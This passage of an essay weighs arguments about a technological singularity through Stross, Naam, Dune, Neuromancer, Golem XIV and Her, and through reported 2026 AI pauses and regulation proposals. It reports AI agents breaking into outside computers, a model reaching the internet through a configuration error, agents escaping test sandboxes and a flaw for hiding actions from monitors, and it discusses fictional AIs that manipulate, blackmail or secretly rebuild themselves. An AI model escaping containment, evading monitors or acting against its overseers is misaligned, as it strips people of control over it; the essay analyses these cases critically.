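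Hanson is right about most of the essay, but he passes over the part that does bear on timing. If nobody wants human-level AI, nobody will pay for it, and it may not arrive for a very long time. A commenter, Simon, had disputed this under Stross's essay, saying he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build such a machine tomorrow if they could. One of Hanson's readers also found a comment in which Stross wrote, "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". Stross was mainly tired of fans asking him exactly when they could upload themselves.

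### Ramez Naam on incentives

The novelist Ramez Naam developed the argument about demand in a guest post on Stross's blog in early 2014. In an updated version, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he says that "very little strong AI work is happening" because there is so little incentive. He describes Google Search as probably the most profitable AI in the world. It combines many techniques for ranking pages, catching spam and matching advertisements, but none of them is a step towards sentience. Making it sentient would take a research project of unknown length and cost, with no obvious benefit to the company. People would like an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions, but Naam thinks it could be "all artifice" and that we would prefer it that way. The novelist Bruce Sterling, quoted by Edge, similarly said that a singularity "has no business model".

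Naam also argues that even a superhuman AI probably wouldn't take off suddenly. He asks what would happen if designing a mind took work in proportion to the square of its intelligence. Suppose a human team with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. In the same amount of time, the AI can do twice as much work as the team, which is enough for a successor 41 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next gain is 19 per cent, then 9, and the series levels off at twice the intelligence of the first AI:

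$$2 \to 2.83 \to 3.36 \to 3.67 \to \dots \to 4$$

The ceiling depends on each round having the same amount of time and a single AI to do the work. If a hundred copies could share the work perfectly, the same rule would give a ceiling of 400.

He also compares AI with Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. That loop has helped to drive Moore's law but has never led to runaway improvement. However, Intel can't copy its engineers, and growth accelerates in the economists' models because researchers can be copied.

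In a 2014 reply to Naam, William Hertling agreed that there would be no sudden takeoff. If an AI tested 1,000 improvements and each took 12 hours to train and check, one round would last about 1.4 years. But he expected copying to make even a slower takeoff dangerous. If the first human-level AI needed 10,000 computers and Moore's law continued, the same program would need 100 computers ten years later and one computer ten years after that. The world would then have a population of human-level AIs.

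Hertling rejected the claim about incentives. More than half the audience at a conference had raised their hands when he asked who would like to have Data, the android in *Star Trek*, as a friend. More importantly, he argued that useful machines need initiative. A customer service agent that works on its own must have goals, motivation to meet them and flexibility in how it does so.

### What companies built

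The market of 2025 and 2026 has mostly supported Hertling. Companies sell agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and can work alone for hours. Stross was right that customers want machines that can take a hint, but this has given companies a reason to build more capable and independent systems, because an agent that needs less supervision saves its user more time. The companies also train general models that can do many different jobs, whereas Naam expected better search engines and other specialised tools. The leading laboratories are openly trying to automate their own research, so a lack of incentive is no longer a reason to think human-level AI won't arrive.

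Stross and Naam may still be right about sentience. Naam pointed out that people once expected a machine to need sentience to play chess or recognise speech. AI now also writes software, and nobody has shown that it feels anything when it does. But a singularity doesn't require sentience. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine only by its intellectual ability, so an AI that is "all artifice" could qualify.

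Stross was too attached to the human example in another way. When a correspondent asked him at the time about human-level AI, he compared the question to asking in 1901 when someone would build a flying machine that lays eggs. Aircraft soon flew faster than any bird, even though they didn't lay eggs. In the comments on his essay, Stross also doubted that a conversational AI would be much use unless it first spent a long time learning about the world around it, as a baby does. Developers have since trained very useful conversational AIs largely on text.

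His claim about motives has held up better than his claim about demand. Companies do try to build systems that serve their users, and the models in the British sabotage tests hardly ever refused to help. But OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An agent might do that just because it pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly, so such incidents don't show that it has wishes of its own. They do count against Stross's conclusion that we risk disaster only if we have self-destructive impulses, because a machine without a will can still do things that nobody wanted.

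The singularity could happen even if Stross is right about AI's motives. An AI centred on its user pursues that user's goals, and many users at AI companies want better AI. Claude can lead part of Anthropic's research without any ambition to improve itself. A lack of that ambition would prevent an intelligence explosion only if people didn't want one either, so Stross's argument about motives depends on his argument about demand.

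### The Eschaton

In *Singularity Sky*, a superhuman intelligence called the Eschaton appears on Earth in the late twenty-first century. According to a review in Strange Horizons, this happens so quickly that humanity doesn't notice until afterwards. The Eschaton scatters people among the stars and then leaves them alone, except that it stops anyone from using time travel in a way that might undo its existence.

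In *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), an online question-and-answer session, Stross explained that the Eschaton gets him past Vinge's singularity and lets his ships travel faster than light. Under relativity, such a ship could in principle also reach the past, and its crew could prevent the events that led to their own voyage. The Eschaton punishes anyone who tries, so history stays consistent.

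The plot depends on this threat. The New Republic, a repressive interstellar state, has a backward colony called Rochard's World. The Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, arrives there and offers advanced tools in exchange for information and entertainment. The New Republic sends a fleet, modelled on the Russian fleet that sailed halfway round the world and was defeated by Japan in 1905. Glenn (2021) explains in *Best 2003 Adventures (3)* that the fleet's plan involves time travel and would bring the Eschaton's punishment down on the whole state.

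The Eschaton is a full singularity, and ordinary human politics continues only because the Eschaton's interests are so narrow. A mind that wanted to protect its existence would have reason to guard against much more than time travel, including human research that might produce a rival. When asked how plausible the novel was, Stross answered "not very", and gave both the Eschaton and faster-than-light travel as reasons.

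The Eschaton has nearly all the traits that Stross later calls unlikely in the essay. It arrives in a sudden takeoff and acts for its own reasons. But Stross hardly changed his mind, since he already considered the novel improbable when he published it.

### Bandwidth in *Accelerando*

*Accelerando* is a harder case because Stross thought it more rigorous. It follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century and beyond. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* describes it as the fullest attempt in science fiction to show what a singularity would do to human life. In the novel, machines take apart the inner planets, except Earth, and turn them into shells of tiny computers around the sun. Some of the minds living there are at least a trillion times as complex as ours.

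These minds stay near their star because if they left, they would lose bandwidth, the rate at which they can exchange data. If a human mind took 10¹⁵ bits to describe and a great mind took a trillion times as many, a link carrying a trillion bits a second would need about 17 minutes to send the human to another star and more than 30 million years to send the great mind, not counting the signal's travel time. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why Stross's human characters can travel between stars when the great minds can't. Amber Macx and her uploaded crew cross three light years in a ship the size of a drinks can.

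The device gives the human characters somewhere to escape to. By the later chapters they can't compete in the posthuman economy, so they retreat to floating cities at Saturn and eventually leave the solar system. The device also offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, which comes up when the crew find an alien communications network and one of them asks why nobody has ever used it to visit Earth.

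This answer to the paradox has the same weakness as Smart's transcension hypothesis, because minds that stay at home could still send out simple machines. Amber's ship shows that a small craft can reach another star.

The novel's narrator describes progress eventually slowing after its acceleration, and Amber denies that there has been a singularity at all, calling it "just a brief burst of acceleration". By then, however, the minds around the sun are far beyond human understanding.

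The novel agrees with the essay in some places. It opens with a phone call from uploaded lobsters who claim to be a Russian AI that wants to defect and keep its autonomy. Stross later said nobody would build that sort of machine, but the lobsters' wish to get away from people comes from an evolved nervous system. The humans who can't keep up with the posthuman economy are also very like Moravec's diver among the dolphins.

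The novel is more optimistic about religion than the essay. About two billion mostly unmodified people shut themselves off from the new civilisation, many behind what the narrator calls fundamentalist firewalls. Yet one of Amber's crew is an imam who has uploaded himself and volunteers for the riskiest part of the voyage, because he may meet someone who has never heard of Muhammad.

Aineko, the family's robotic cat, conflicts most clearly with the essay. It begins as a pet that Manfred Macx, Amber's father, plugs in to recharge, and becomes a superintelligence that manipulates the family for its own purposes. Stross later described its body as a sock puppet used by "an abusive monster", which had worked out that people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a furry toy.

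## Bans on thinking machines: Dune, Neuromancer and the pauses of 2026

Stross doubts that anyone will want human-level AI enough to build it. If he is wrong, others could still forbid it, which Chalmers calls active prevention. Two famous novels contain such a ban. The ban in Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) has lasted more than ten thousand years when the story begins, while the one in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) fails by the end of the book.

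### Herbert's commandment

*Dune* takes place in an interstellar empire that has spaceships, force shields and nuclear weapons but no computers. According to the novel's glossary, the Butlerian Jihad was a 93-year crusade against computers and conscious robots. It left a commandment in the empire's main scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The name probably refers to Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country where people destroyed their machines because they feared the machines would evolve to rule them.

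An empire of many planets needs a lot of calculation, so schools grew up to train people for it. Mentats memorise huge amounts of information and reason from it very quickly, and the great noble families employ them as advisers. The Spacing Guild's navigators guide ships between the stars using spice, a drug that lets them see a little way into the future. The Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood, train their minds and bodies for politics and secretly run a breeding programme. One of them tells the young hero, Paul Atreides, that the revolt took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop.

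She also tells him why people revolted. They had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let other people with machines enslave them. Herbert therefore worries about who controls the machines rather than about the machines' own goals. Stross's ideal AI, devoted to its user, would not ease that worry, because the user might be a tyrant.

Many readers know a different version from *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), a prequel by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson, in which free humans fight an empire of robots under an AI called Omnius. Herbert's idea remains in the backstory, where ambitious humans used the machines to conquer everyone else and then lost control of them. But the enemy is now the machines themselves, and the war begins in earnest after a robot kills Serena Butler's child.

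The two versions support different bans. If the danger is that machines will turn on people, solving alignment, which means reliably giving machines the right goals, would remove the reason for the ban. But it might make things worse if the danger is that a few people will use machines to rule the rest.

By Herbert's own standard, the ban achieves rather little, because people still rule other people, using trained minds instead of computers. The empire in *Dune* has an emperor, hereditary nobles and slaves, and one noble family keeps a mentat whose makers deliberately twisted his character.

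The ban also weakens over time. The glossary mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that escaped the worst of the crusade and kept their machine industries. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), set about 3,500 years after the first novel, the emperor himself buys forbidden devices from Ix. He describes an Ixian idea for a self-improving weapon that would hunt down all life. By *Heretics of Dune* (1984), Ixian machines can guide starships. Spice had come from a single planet, so anyone who wanted to travel without depending on its rulers had a strong reason to replace the navigators.

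### The Turing police

AIs are legal in *Neuromancer*. Companies own them, and some have limited Swiss citizenship. But an international force, which Gibson named after Alan Turing, stops them from becoming more intelligent. A recording of a dead hacker tells the hero, a hacker called Case, that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". If an AI starts working out how to make itself smarter, the Turing police will wipe it.

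Herbert's commandment forbids even modest computers, while Gibson's police try to prevent only recursive self-improvement. The narrower ban deprives society of much less, because people can keep the AIs they already find useful. However, it leaves capable machines in private hands, with only a few restraints to stop them from improving themselves.

The rich, reclusive Tessier-Ashpool family owns two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, and the restraints on them fail because one of the family's founders, Marie-France Tessier, wanted them to. She hoped her descendants would live in partnership with such minds, and apparently built into Wintermute a compulsion to unite with Neuromancer. To do this, Wintermute needs people to break through the software defences around the other AI and to speak a password, which Wintermute cannot know, into a terminal in the family's home in orbit.

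So Wintermute hires people. It has surgeons repair the nerve damage that ended Case's career and plant sacs of toxin in his arteries that will undo the repair unless he finishes the job. Three officers of the Turing police arrest Case for conspiring to augment an AI, but Wintermute uses nearby machines to kill them. Case then gets through the defences with a Chinese military virus, the family's heiress gives the password, and the two AIs merge.

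The new mind later appears on a screen in Case's hotel room. When Case asks whether it is running the world now, it answers, "Things aren't different. Things are things." It is interested in another of its kind, which it has found in transmissions from the Centauri system that people recorded in the 1970s without understanding them. Case spends some of his pay on a new liver and pancreas and goes back to work.

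Human life therefore goes on much as before, although the ban has failed completely. This outcome depends on what the freed AI happens to want, not on the police, and nobody knew what it would want when they released it. The AI is also not completely detached from people. In *Count Zero* (1986), set seven years later, parts of it appear to people in the computer network as voodoo gods and make bargains with them.

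### What a ban needs

Judging by these two novels, a ban needs four things to last. Everyone who could build the forbidden machine has to agree to the ban, or at least submit to it. Somebody has to be able to detect cheating. The penalty for cheating has to outweigh the potential gain. People also need a substitute for what they give up, because otherwise they will always be tempted to cheat.

Herbert's ban has wide support, and his society has substitutes for the machines. He says little about who looks for illegal computers, but a religious ban needs less policing because most believers wouldn't want them. He is much more exact about nuclear weapons. If a family uses them against people, the others may destroy its planet. Paul gets around this rule by using them on a mountain range. The ban's phrase "in the likeness of a human mind" leaves similar room for argument, and the Ixians profit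 from that.

In Gibson's novel, the police can detect violations of the ban and punish them drastically, but they catch the conspiracy too late. The AI breaking the ban can also bribe, blackmail and kill. The threat of prison can't deter Case, because he will lose his career again if he stops. The AI acts under a compulsion, so the threat of destruction can't deter it either. One owner and the AI itself don't agree to the ban.

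### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In 2026, some companies slowed down for a while, and some of their leaders asked for laws that would require everyone to slow down. Nothing that companies or governments did that year amounted to a ban on more capable AI.

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

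Before resuming training, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses. The agents were following instructions, so this is not evidence that they wanted to escape. But it suggests that Gibson's police face a real problem, because anyone who monitors such systems needs defences that the systems can't break. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had meanwhile found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

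In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known call for a general slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Employees of the leading laboratories also published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A letter can show that people inside several companies agree, but it gives nobody the power to check on or punish a company.

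On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new model or using it internally, and outside evaluators would get access similar to that of employees. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. Except for safety work, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

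This waiting period would put a legal minimum on Ord's generation time. With a 60-day wait, a company could complete at most about six rounds a year, so if each round doubled capability, growth could not go much above 64-fold a year. But the older model could keep doing research during the wait. The rule also covers only models that are much more capable, so a company might try to advance in steps too small to trigger it.

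Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He supposes that Claude would need six more generations to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six 90-day waits would add almost 18 months. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Amodei rejects a complete stop as neither practical nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to get there first.

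Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, questions how anyone outside the company would know, since nobody else saw the original date or will see the training begin. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. He also points out that new Claude models came out in September and November as usual. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic had also been speeding up.

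OpenAI published its own proposal on the day of Amodei's second essay. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want limits on how much more intelligent than people AI can become, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but later training can make a model much better at practical tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss much of that improvement.

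Governments have done less. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, check the monitoring internally, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

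A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October. Under its charter, as described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will consider whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its report is due within 120 days, around February. Democratic critics replied that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards.

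The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had been launched and the two countries were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on.

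| Measure | Agreement | Detection | Penalty | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | One company | Mostly its own account | None | Its existing models |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | One company | Its own account | Only for misleading investors | Its existing models |
| Employees' letter | Its signatories | None | None | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier companies under US law, if Congress passes it | Tests, incident reports and evaluators inside companies | Regulators can block training, use or release | Existing models and safety research |
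| White House accord | Six companies | Internal teams and outside auditors | None beyond existing law | Not needed, since development continues |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments, on warnings only | Each side reports its own incidents | None | Not needed, since development continues |

Only Amodei's proposal comes close to meeting all four conditions, but it isn't law and, even if it were, it would not bind laboratories in China. The measures already in place took away so little that it was easy to replace. A company can sell last month's model during an 11-day pause, but it would find it much harder to sell an old model in the fifth year of a ban, with a foreign competitor selling something better.

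### Whether prevention can last

A company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals and may achieve nothing. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Amodei argues for compulsory rules because a single company that ignored voluntary ones could endanger the public. The same reasoning applies to countries. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He also thinks the modest results of the September summit may be near the most the two countries can manage.

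This resembles the objection that one expanding civilisation is enough to fill a galaxy, but enforcing a ban on Earth is less hopeless. Only a few organisations can train the most advanced models, and they can't easily do it in secret. A training run on 100,000 chips, each using 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, needs 140 megawatts, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, and inspectors could read its meters. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Inspectors could therefore start by counting hardware instead of having to discover what a program was thinking, as the Turing police did.

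The limited spread of nuclear weapons also gives some hope that a ban could work. Nine countries have them, many fewer than could probably build them, and inspectors who count centrifuges are part of the reason. But a ban on thinking machines might fail if even one country broke it. A new nuclear power doesn't usually end the balance between the old ones, while the first country to set off an intelligence explosion might leave all the others behind.

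Counting chips also becomes less useful over time. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips by satellite, but 400 chips would fit in an ordinary office building. The number of chips needed would probably fall more slowly under a ban, because much of the progress in algorithms comes from large research teams running experiments on many chips, and a serious ban would also restrict those experiments. A secret project would also have to find its own improvements if nobody else was publishing any.

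Amodei would rather set thresholds for what a model can do than limit computing power. Such thresholds don't go out of date when algorithms improve, but inspectors have to test the model inside the laboratory, and a rival government may refuse to let them in. Inspectors can check a limit on chips largely from outside, but regulators would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. A treaty between the United States and China would probably need both kinds of rule, but the dialogue that began in November doesn't cover either.

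## Stanisław Lem's Golem XIV and the film Her: machines that withdraw

In *Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, and in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), machines become superhuman, which a ban would have to prevent, and then leave. The freed AI in *Neuromancer* also loses interest in people, but Gibson says little about why, while Lem's computer explains its reasons in a lecture.

Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete work in 1981. It has almost no plot and is written as a scholarly edition from 2047, with a scientist's foreword, a retired general's introduction, instructions for visitors, two of the computer's lectures and an afterword.

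### From strategists to philosophers

Lem's *Golem XIV*, which appears in full in the English edition of his collection *Imaginary Magnitude*, imagines an arms race in strategic thinking. The Pentagon wants a computer that can plan wars better than any general. Just after 2000, its engineers stop designing each new model and let programs evolve on a national computer network at night, when demand is low. This produces 65 generations in barely ten years.

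An intelligence explosion is therefore under way. The general explains that the builders knew of a threshold below which no machine could improve itself. He compares it to the critical mass of uranium, below which a chain reaction dies out because each atom that splits causes, on average, fewer than one other to split. Mikhail Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research, proposed half a century later, uses the same idea.

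The builders make obedience to the president and loyalty to the national interest innate in these machines, much as evolution does with the sex drive, rather than teaching them ethics. Officials ridicule a professor who warns that a clever enough computer could still question every principle it was given, and could find a way round any that it couldn't openly oppose.

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, the United States spends $276 billion on military computers that turn to philosophy instead. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and its owners dismantle it. Golem XIV announces that it has no interest in American supremacy, and threats don't change its mind. Another machine, Supermaster, tells Congress that geopolitics is trivial compared with questions about the nature of existence. Honest Annie, whose name is short for "annihilator", receives nine months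 of education and then stops answering.

The Pentagon lends Golem and Annie to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Annie never speaks to the scientists there. Golem lectures to them for several years and then also falls silent.

### A theory of levels

In its last lecture, Golem argues that intelligence differs in kind as well as amount. Evolution enlarged the human brain for about two million years, then reached a boundary it couldn't cross. Minds beyond that boundary can grow only by enlarging themselves. Golem thinks the step from an average person to Einstein is very small compared with crossing it, and says it would rather be an ordinary man than a genius chimpanzee.

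Golem places itself just one step above people. Above it are a series of barriers, which it calls "irrevocable transitions". The philosopher Karolina Owczarek stresses this one-way movement in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* (2019), which ranks humans at the bottom, Golem in the middle and Annie at the top. Golem suspects that Annie was once like Golem, saw the way up and took it without noticing that she could never come back.

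Golem could have followed her but has stopped to think. Many routes lead upwards, and choosing one means giving up the rest. Golem can think up to 400,000 times as fast as a person, so six years at MIT could give it the equivalent of 2.4 million years to decide, and it still hasn't chosen. Salib's AI holds back because its successor might have different goals. Golem waits for a simpler reason. It can't see where the routes lead, and it couldn't reverse its choice.

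On this theory, people might never see a singularity for any of three reasons: intelligence doesn't grow smoothly, trying to increase it is dangerous, and the minds that succeed stop talking to less intelligent ones.

Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that a slightly better mind can build a slightly better successor. But if minds come in levels and each round of improvement gains less than the last, the small gains may never add up to the next level, though a single good redesign might reach it. Such barriers make growth uneven without setting a ceiling, and Golem says outright that there is no limit.

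The crossings are dangerous partly because nobody can turn back. The book also describes many machines that went wrong on the way to higher intelligence. Two prototypes suffer from an indecision that their builders call machine neurosis, and the factory rejects Golem XIII because of an incurable "schizophrenic defect". Golem knows that its listeners expect it to keep growing until its mind becomes confused or its hardware fails, and asks them to withhold that judgement for a while. If half the minds that attempted each crossing were destroyed, only one in 32 would survive five crossings. But one survivor is enough for a singularity, so the danger can't explain why a singularity hasn't happened unless the odds are far worse or very few minds ever try.

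Lem gives the fullest explanation for the silence. Part of it appears in a spoof advertisement for an encyclopedia of the future, another section of *Imaginary Magnitude*. A sample entry describes a hierarchy of languages above our own. In these languages, single words stand for long explanations, as "drive-in" stands for "a business that serves customers in their cars" in English. Golem can use eighteen of these languages and has calculated that at least five more exist. One short sentence in the third language would take about 135 years to say in ours.

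If that sentence takes five seconds to say in the original, three levels compress it by a factor of about 850 million, or roughly 950 per level. At the same rate, a five-second remark in the sixth language would take us more than 100 billion years to say, several times the age of the universe. We can't shorten the translation by inventing a short word for an idea, because we would first have to understand the idea, and the explanation is longer than a human life.

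Golem says in the lecture that when the gap between two minds becomes astronomical, the stronger can't tell the weaker anything it considers important. The stronger mind then becomes inclined to say nothing, because anything it said would be a gross simplification. This is a good reason to give up philosophical conversation with us, but not all contact. A parent can't explain electricity to a two-year-old but can still keep the child away from the socket. A mind far above Golem could hand over a cure for cancer without explaining how it found one, so it would fall completely silent only if it also didn't care to help us.

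### Explanations for Golem's silence

The book never settles why Golem stops talking. Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*, a page on the writer's official website, calls its departure from the human world "inexplicable". The invented contributors disagree about Golem even while it is still lecturing, and between them they leave the reader with several possibilities:

- Golem has crossed the next barrier. It announced in its last lecture that it would leave, and was only putting off the step. Owczarek points out that Annie produces her own energy by thinking, while Golem needs an outside supply until near the end of the book, when this changes.
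- It is bored. Richard Popp, who signs the afterword, believes that Golem has no interest in people because it can't learn anything essential from them. Irving Creve, who writes the foreword, disagrees and thinks that humanity as a species interests it a great deal.
- It has broken down, as several earlier machines did.
- It is hiding something. The general complains that Golem secretly rebuilt itself while its makers still thought they controlled it. Golem admitted to a congressional committee that it had told nobody.
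- It never existed. Some people in the book believe that MIT's computer scientists wrote the lectures themselves.

When Annie stopped answering, the authorities suspected her builders of sabotage. A court later ruled that the machines' behaviour was the inevitable result of the evolution of artificial intelligence.

These possibilities have very different implications for the future, but they look much the same from outside. Dials in the conference room show how much power Golem is using and how much of it is taking part in the discussion. The instructions warn visitors that the dials measure only physical processes, not the quality of its thought. They would be even less useful for a machine that makes its own energy. If a real AI stopped responding, its developers would probably restart it, and they would reasonably look for a fault before considering that it had moved to a higher level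 of existence.

### Companions who leave

The AIs in *Her* are a consumer product. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man who is getting divorced, buys a talking operating system that adapts to him. It calls itself Samantha, a name it says it chose from a book of 180,000 names in two hundredths of a second. Theodore would need 50 hours to read that book at one name a second.

Theodore and Samantha, his operating system, fall in love. Samantha then begins to spend time with other operating systems, which have created a simulation of the dead philosopher Alan Watts. The operating systems write an upgrade that lets them run without matter. Samantha admits that while she talks to Theodore she is also talking to 8,316 others, and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards all the operating systems leave together.

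Samantha tells Theodore that being with him is like reading a book she loves, but so slowly that the words have drifted far apart, and that she now lives in the spaces between them. If she experienced conversation at her reading speed, nine million times the human pace, a one-second pause would feel like more than three months.

After the superhuman AIs leave in *Her*, the city works just as it did before. The film shows no blackouts or ruined companies, and the only visible damage is that many people are heartbroken. Theodore writes an apology to his former wife and sits on a roof with a friend whose own AI has gone.

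Golem quotes St Paul's letter on love, agrees that it has none and adds that it doesn't want any, whereas Samantha tells Theodore she loves him as she leaves. So a machine can withdraw without being cold, but Samantha's affection makes it harder to explain why she leaves completely. She can hold thousands of conversations at once, so a tiny part of her could stay with Theodore. Golem usually devotes only between a tenth and a hundredth of itself to its own seminars. Lem at least has an answer, because crossing a barrier may transform the whole mind and leave no part that could talk to us. But Golem could presumably copy itself before crossing.

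### What a departing mind leaves behind

A mind that leaves also has to give up its computers, its power supply and the rest of the planet, all of which it could use. Both stories avoid this problem by changing the physics. Annie makes energy by thinking, and Samantha no longer needs matter. Minds that Sublime in Iain M. Banks's novels avoid it in a similar way. In the physics we know, a mind needs something physical to run on, and computation uses up energy or some other ordered resource, as in the dispute over aestivation.

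Golem's motives don't solve the problem either. Creve says that it has no interest in power and shares only one trait with people, an intense curiosity that nothing can restrain. But a curious mind could use resources to build telescopes, particle accelerators or more of itself. The spoof encyclopedia suggests that some of the higher languages may need a machine so large that all the matter in the universe wouldn't be enough to build it. If becoming more intelligent takes matter, a mind that wants to keep doing so has good reason to take ours.

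Lem seems to have seen this, because his higher minds don't all stay small. According to Owczarek, some act in interstellar space, which is how intelligence settles the universe. A mind may eventually take the form of vast cosmic events. Owczarek quotes the critic Jerzy Jarzębski, who says such events can then be read as physics or as thought. Another spoof in *Imaginary Magnitude*, about a history of literature written by computers, treats quasars as the work of engineers trying to skip ahead to a better phase of the universe.

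This is a clever answer to the Fermi paradox, since we could be seeing superhuman minds and mistaking them for natural objects. But it drops the assumption that such minds leave resources alone. On this account, they have only stopped talking to us, and the Earth survives because none of them has needed it yet. The idea is also almost impossible to test. Astronomers can explain quasars as matter falling into giant black holes, and they have measured nothing that requires a mind to explain it.

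### Why people don't build another

Even if one machine leaves, its makers still have the blueprints. In *Her*, the company has just learned that millions of people will pay for a product like Samantha. It could reinstall the version from before the upgrade, keep the operating systems from talking to one another and be selling them again within weeks. All the operating systems leave in the film, but if they share a design, thousands of them may leave for the same reason, so their departure is weak evidence of what a rival company's design would do.

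The Pentagon in Lem's story builds other machines besides Golem. Annie has a completely new design and Supermaster comes from a separate army project, yet they lose interest in war as well. Withdrawal can prevent a singularity permanently only if it is a law that any mind above a certain level of intelligence drops the goals its makers gave it. The standard argument that AI is dangerous, which Salib starts from, assumes that no such law exists.

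Golem argues for such a law on the grounds that in animals the instinct for self-preservation came first, and intelligence developed later to serve it. A machine can have the intelligence without the instinct, so it needn't want to survive, rule or own anything. Golem adds that it would have to "degrade" itself intellectually to become a person. In a comment on Lem.pl, Lem says that writing the lecture led him to conclude that a brain can exist separately from a personality, but he rejects Golem's view that human emotions are redundant.

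That may be right about instincts, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on them, since a machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself. Golem behaves as he would predict when it secretly rebuilds itself until nobody can control it. Lem also doesn't explain why Golem's curiosity survives when it questions everything else. A mind that can reject patriotism could presumably reject curiosity too, and then it would have no reason to make itself more intelligent.

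If machines like Golem always withdrew, that would have one advantage over a ban, which a country might break to gain a decisive weapon. A country that secretly built its own Golem would get a machine that preferred philosophy to war. The arms race would lose its point once everyone believed this, but that might take a long time. In the book, the CIA takes the lack of any news about Soviet machines as proof that the Soviet Union is hiding them.

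But people wouldn't have to build machines that leave. Golem VI commanded NATO's manoeuvres in 2020 and beat a team of the best West Point graduates without questioning its orders. The Pentagon could have stopped there and made a thousand copies. A developer who knew roughly how intelligent machines can be before they lose interest would aim just below that level and discard any model that showed signs of withdrawing. This would limit the intelligence of the machines people can use, but neither story requires that limit to be low. A thousand obedient strategists, each better than any human general, could change the world a good deal before any of them withdrew.

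## Iain M. Banks's Culture: superior machines that hold back

The Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks run from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). In them, people have lived for thousands of years with machines far more intelligent than any human. Unlike the machines in *Golem XIV* and *Her*, these machines do not leave people behind.

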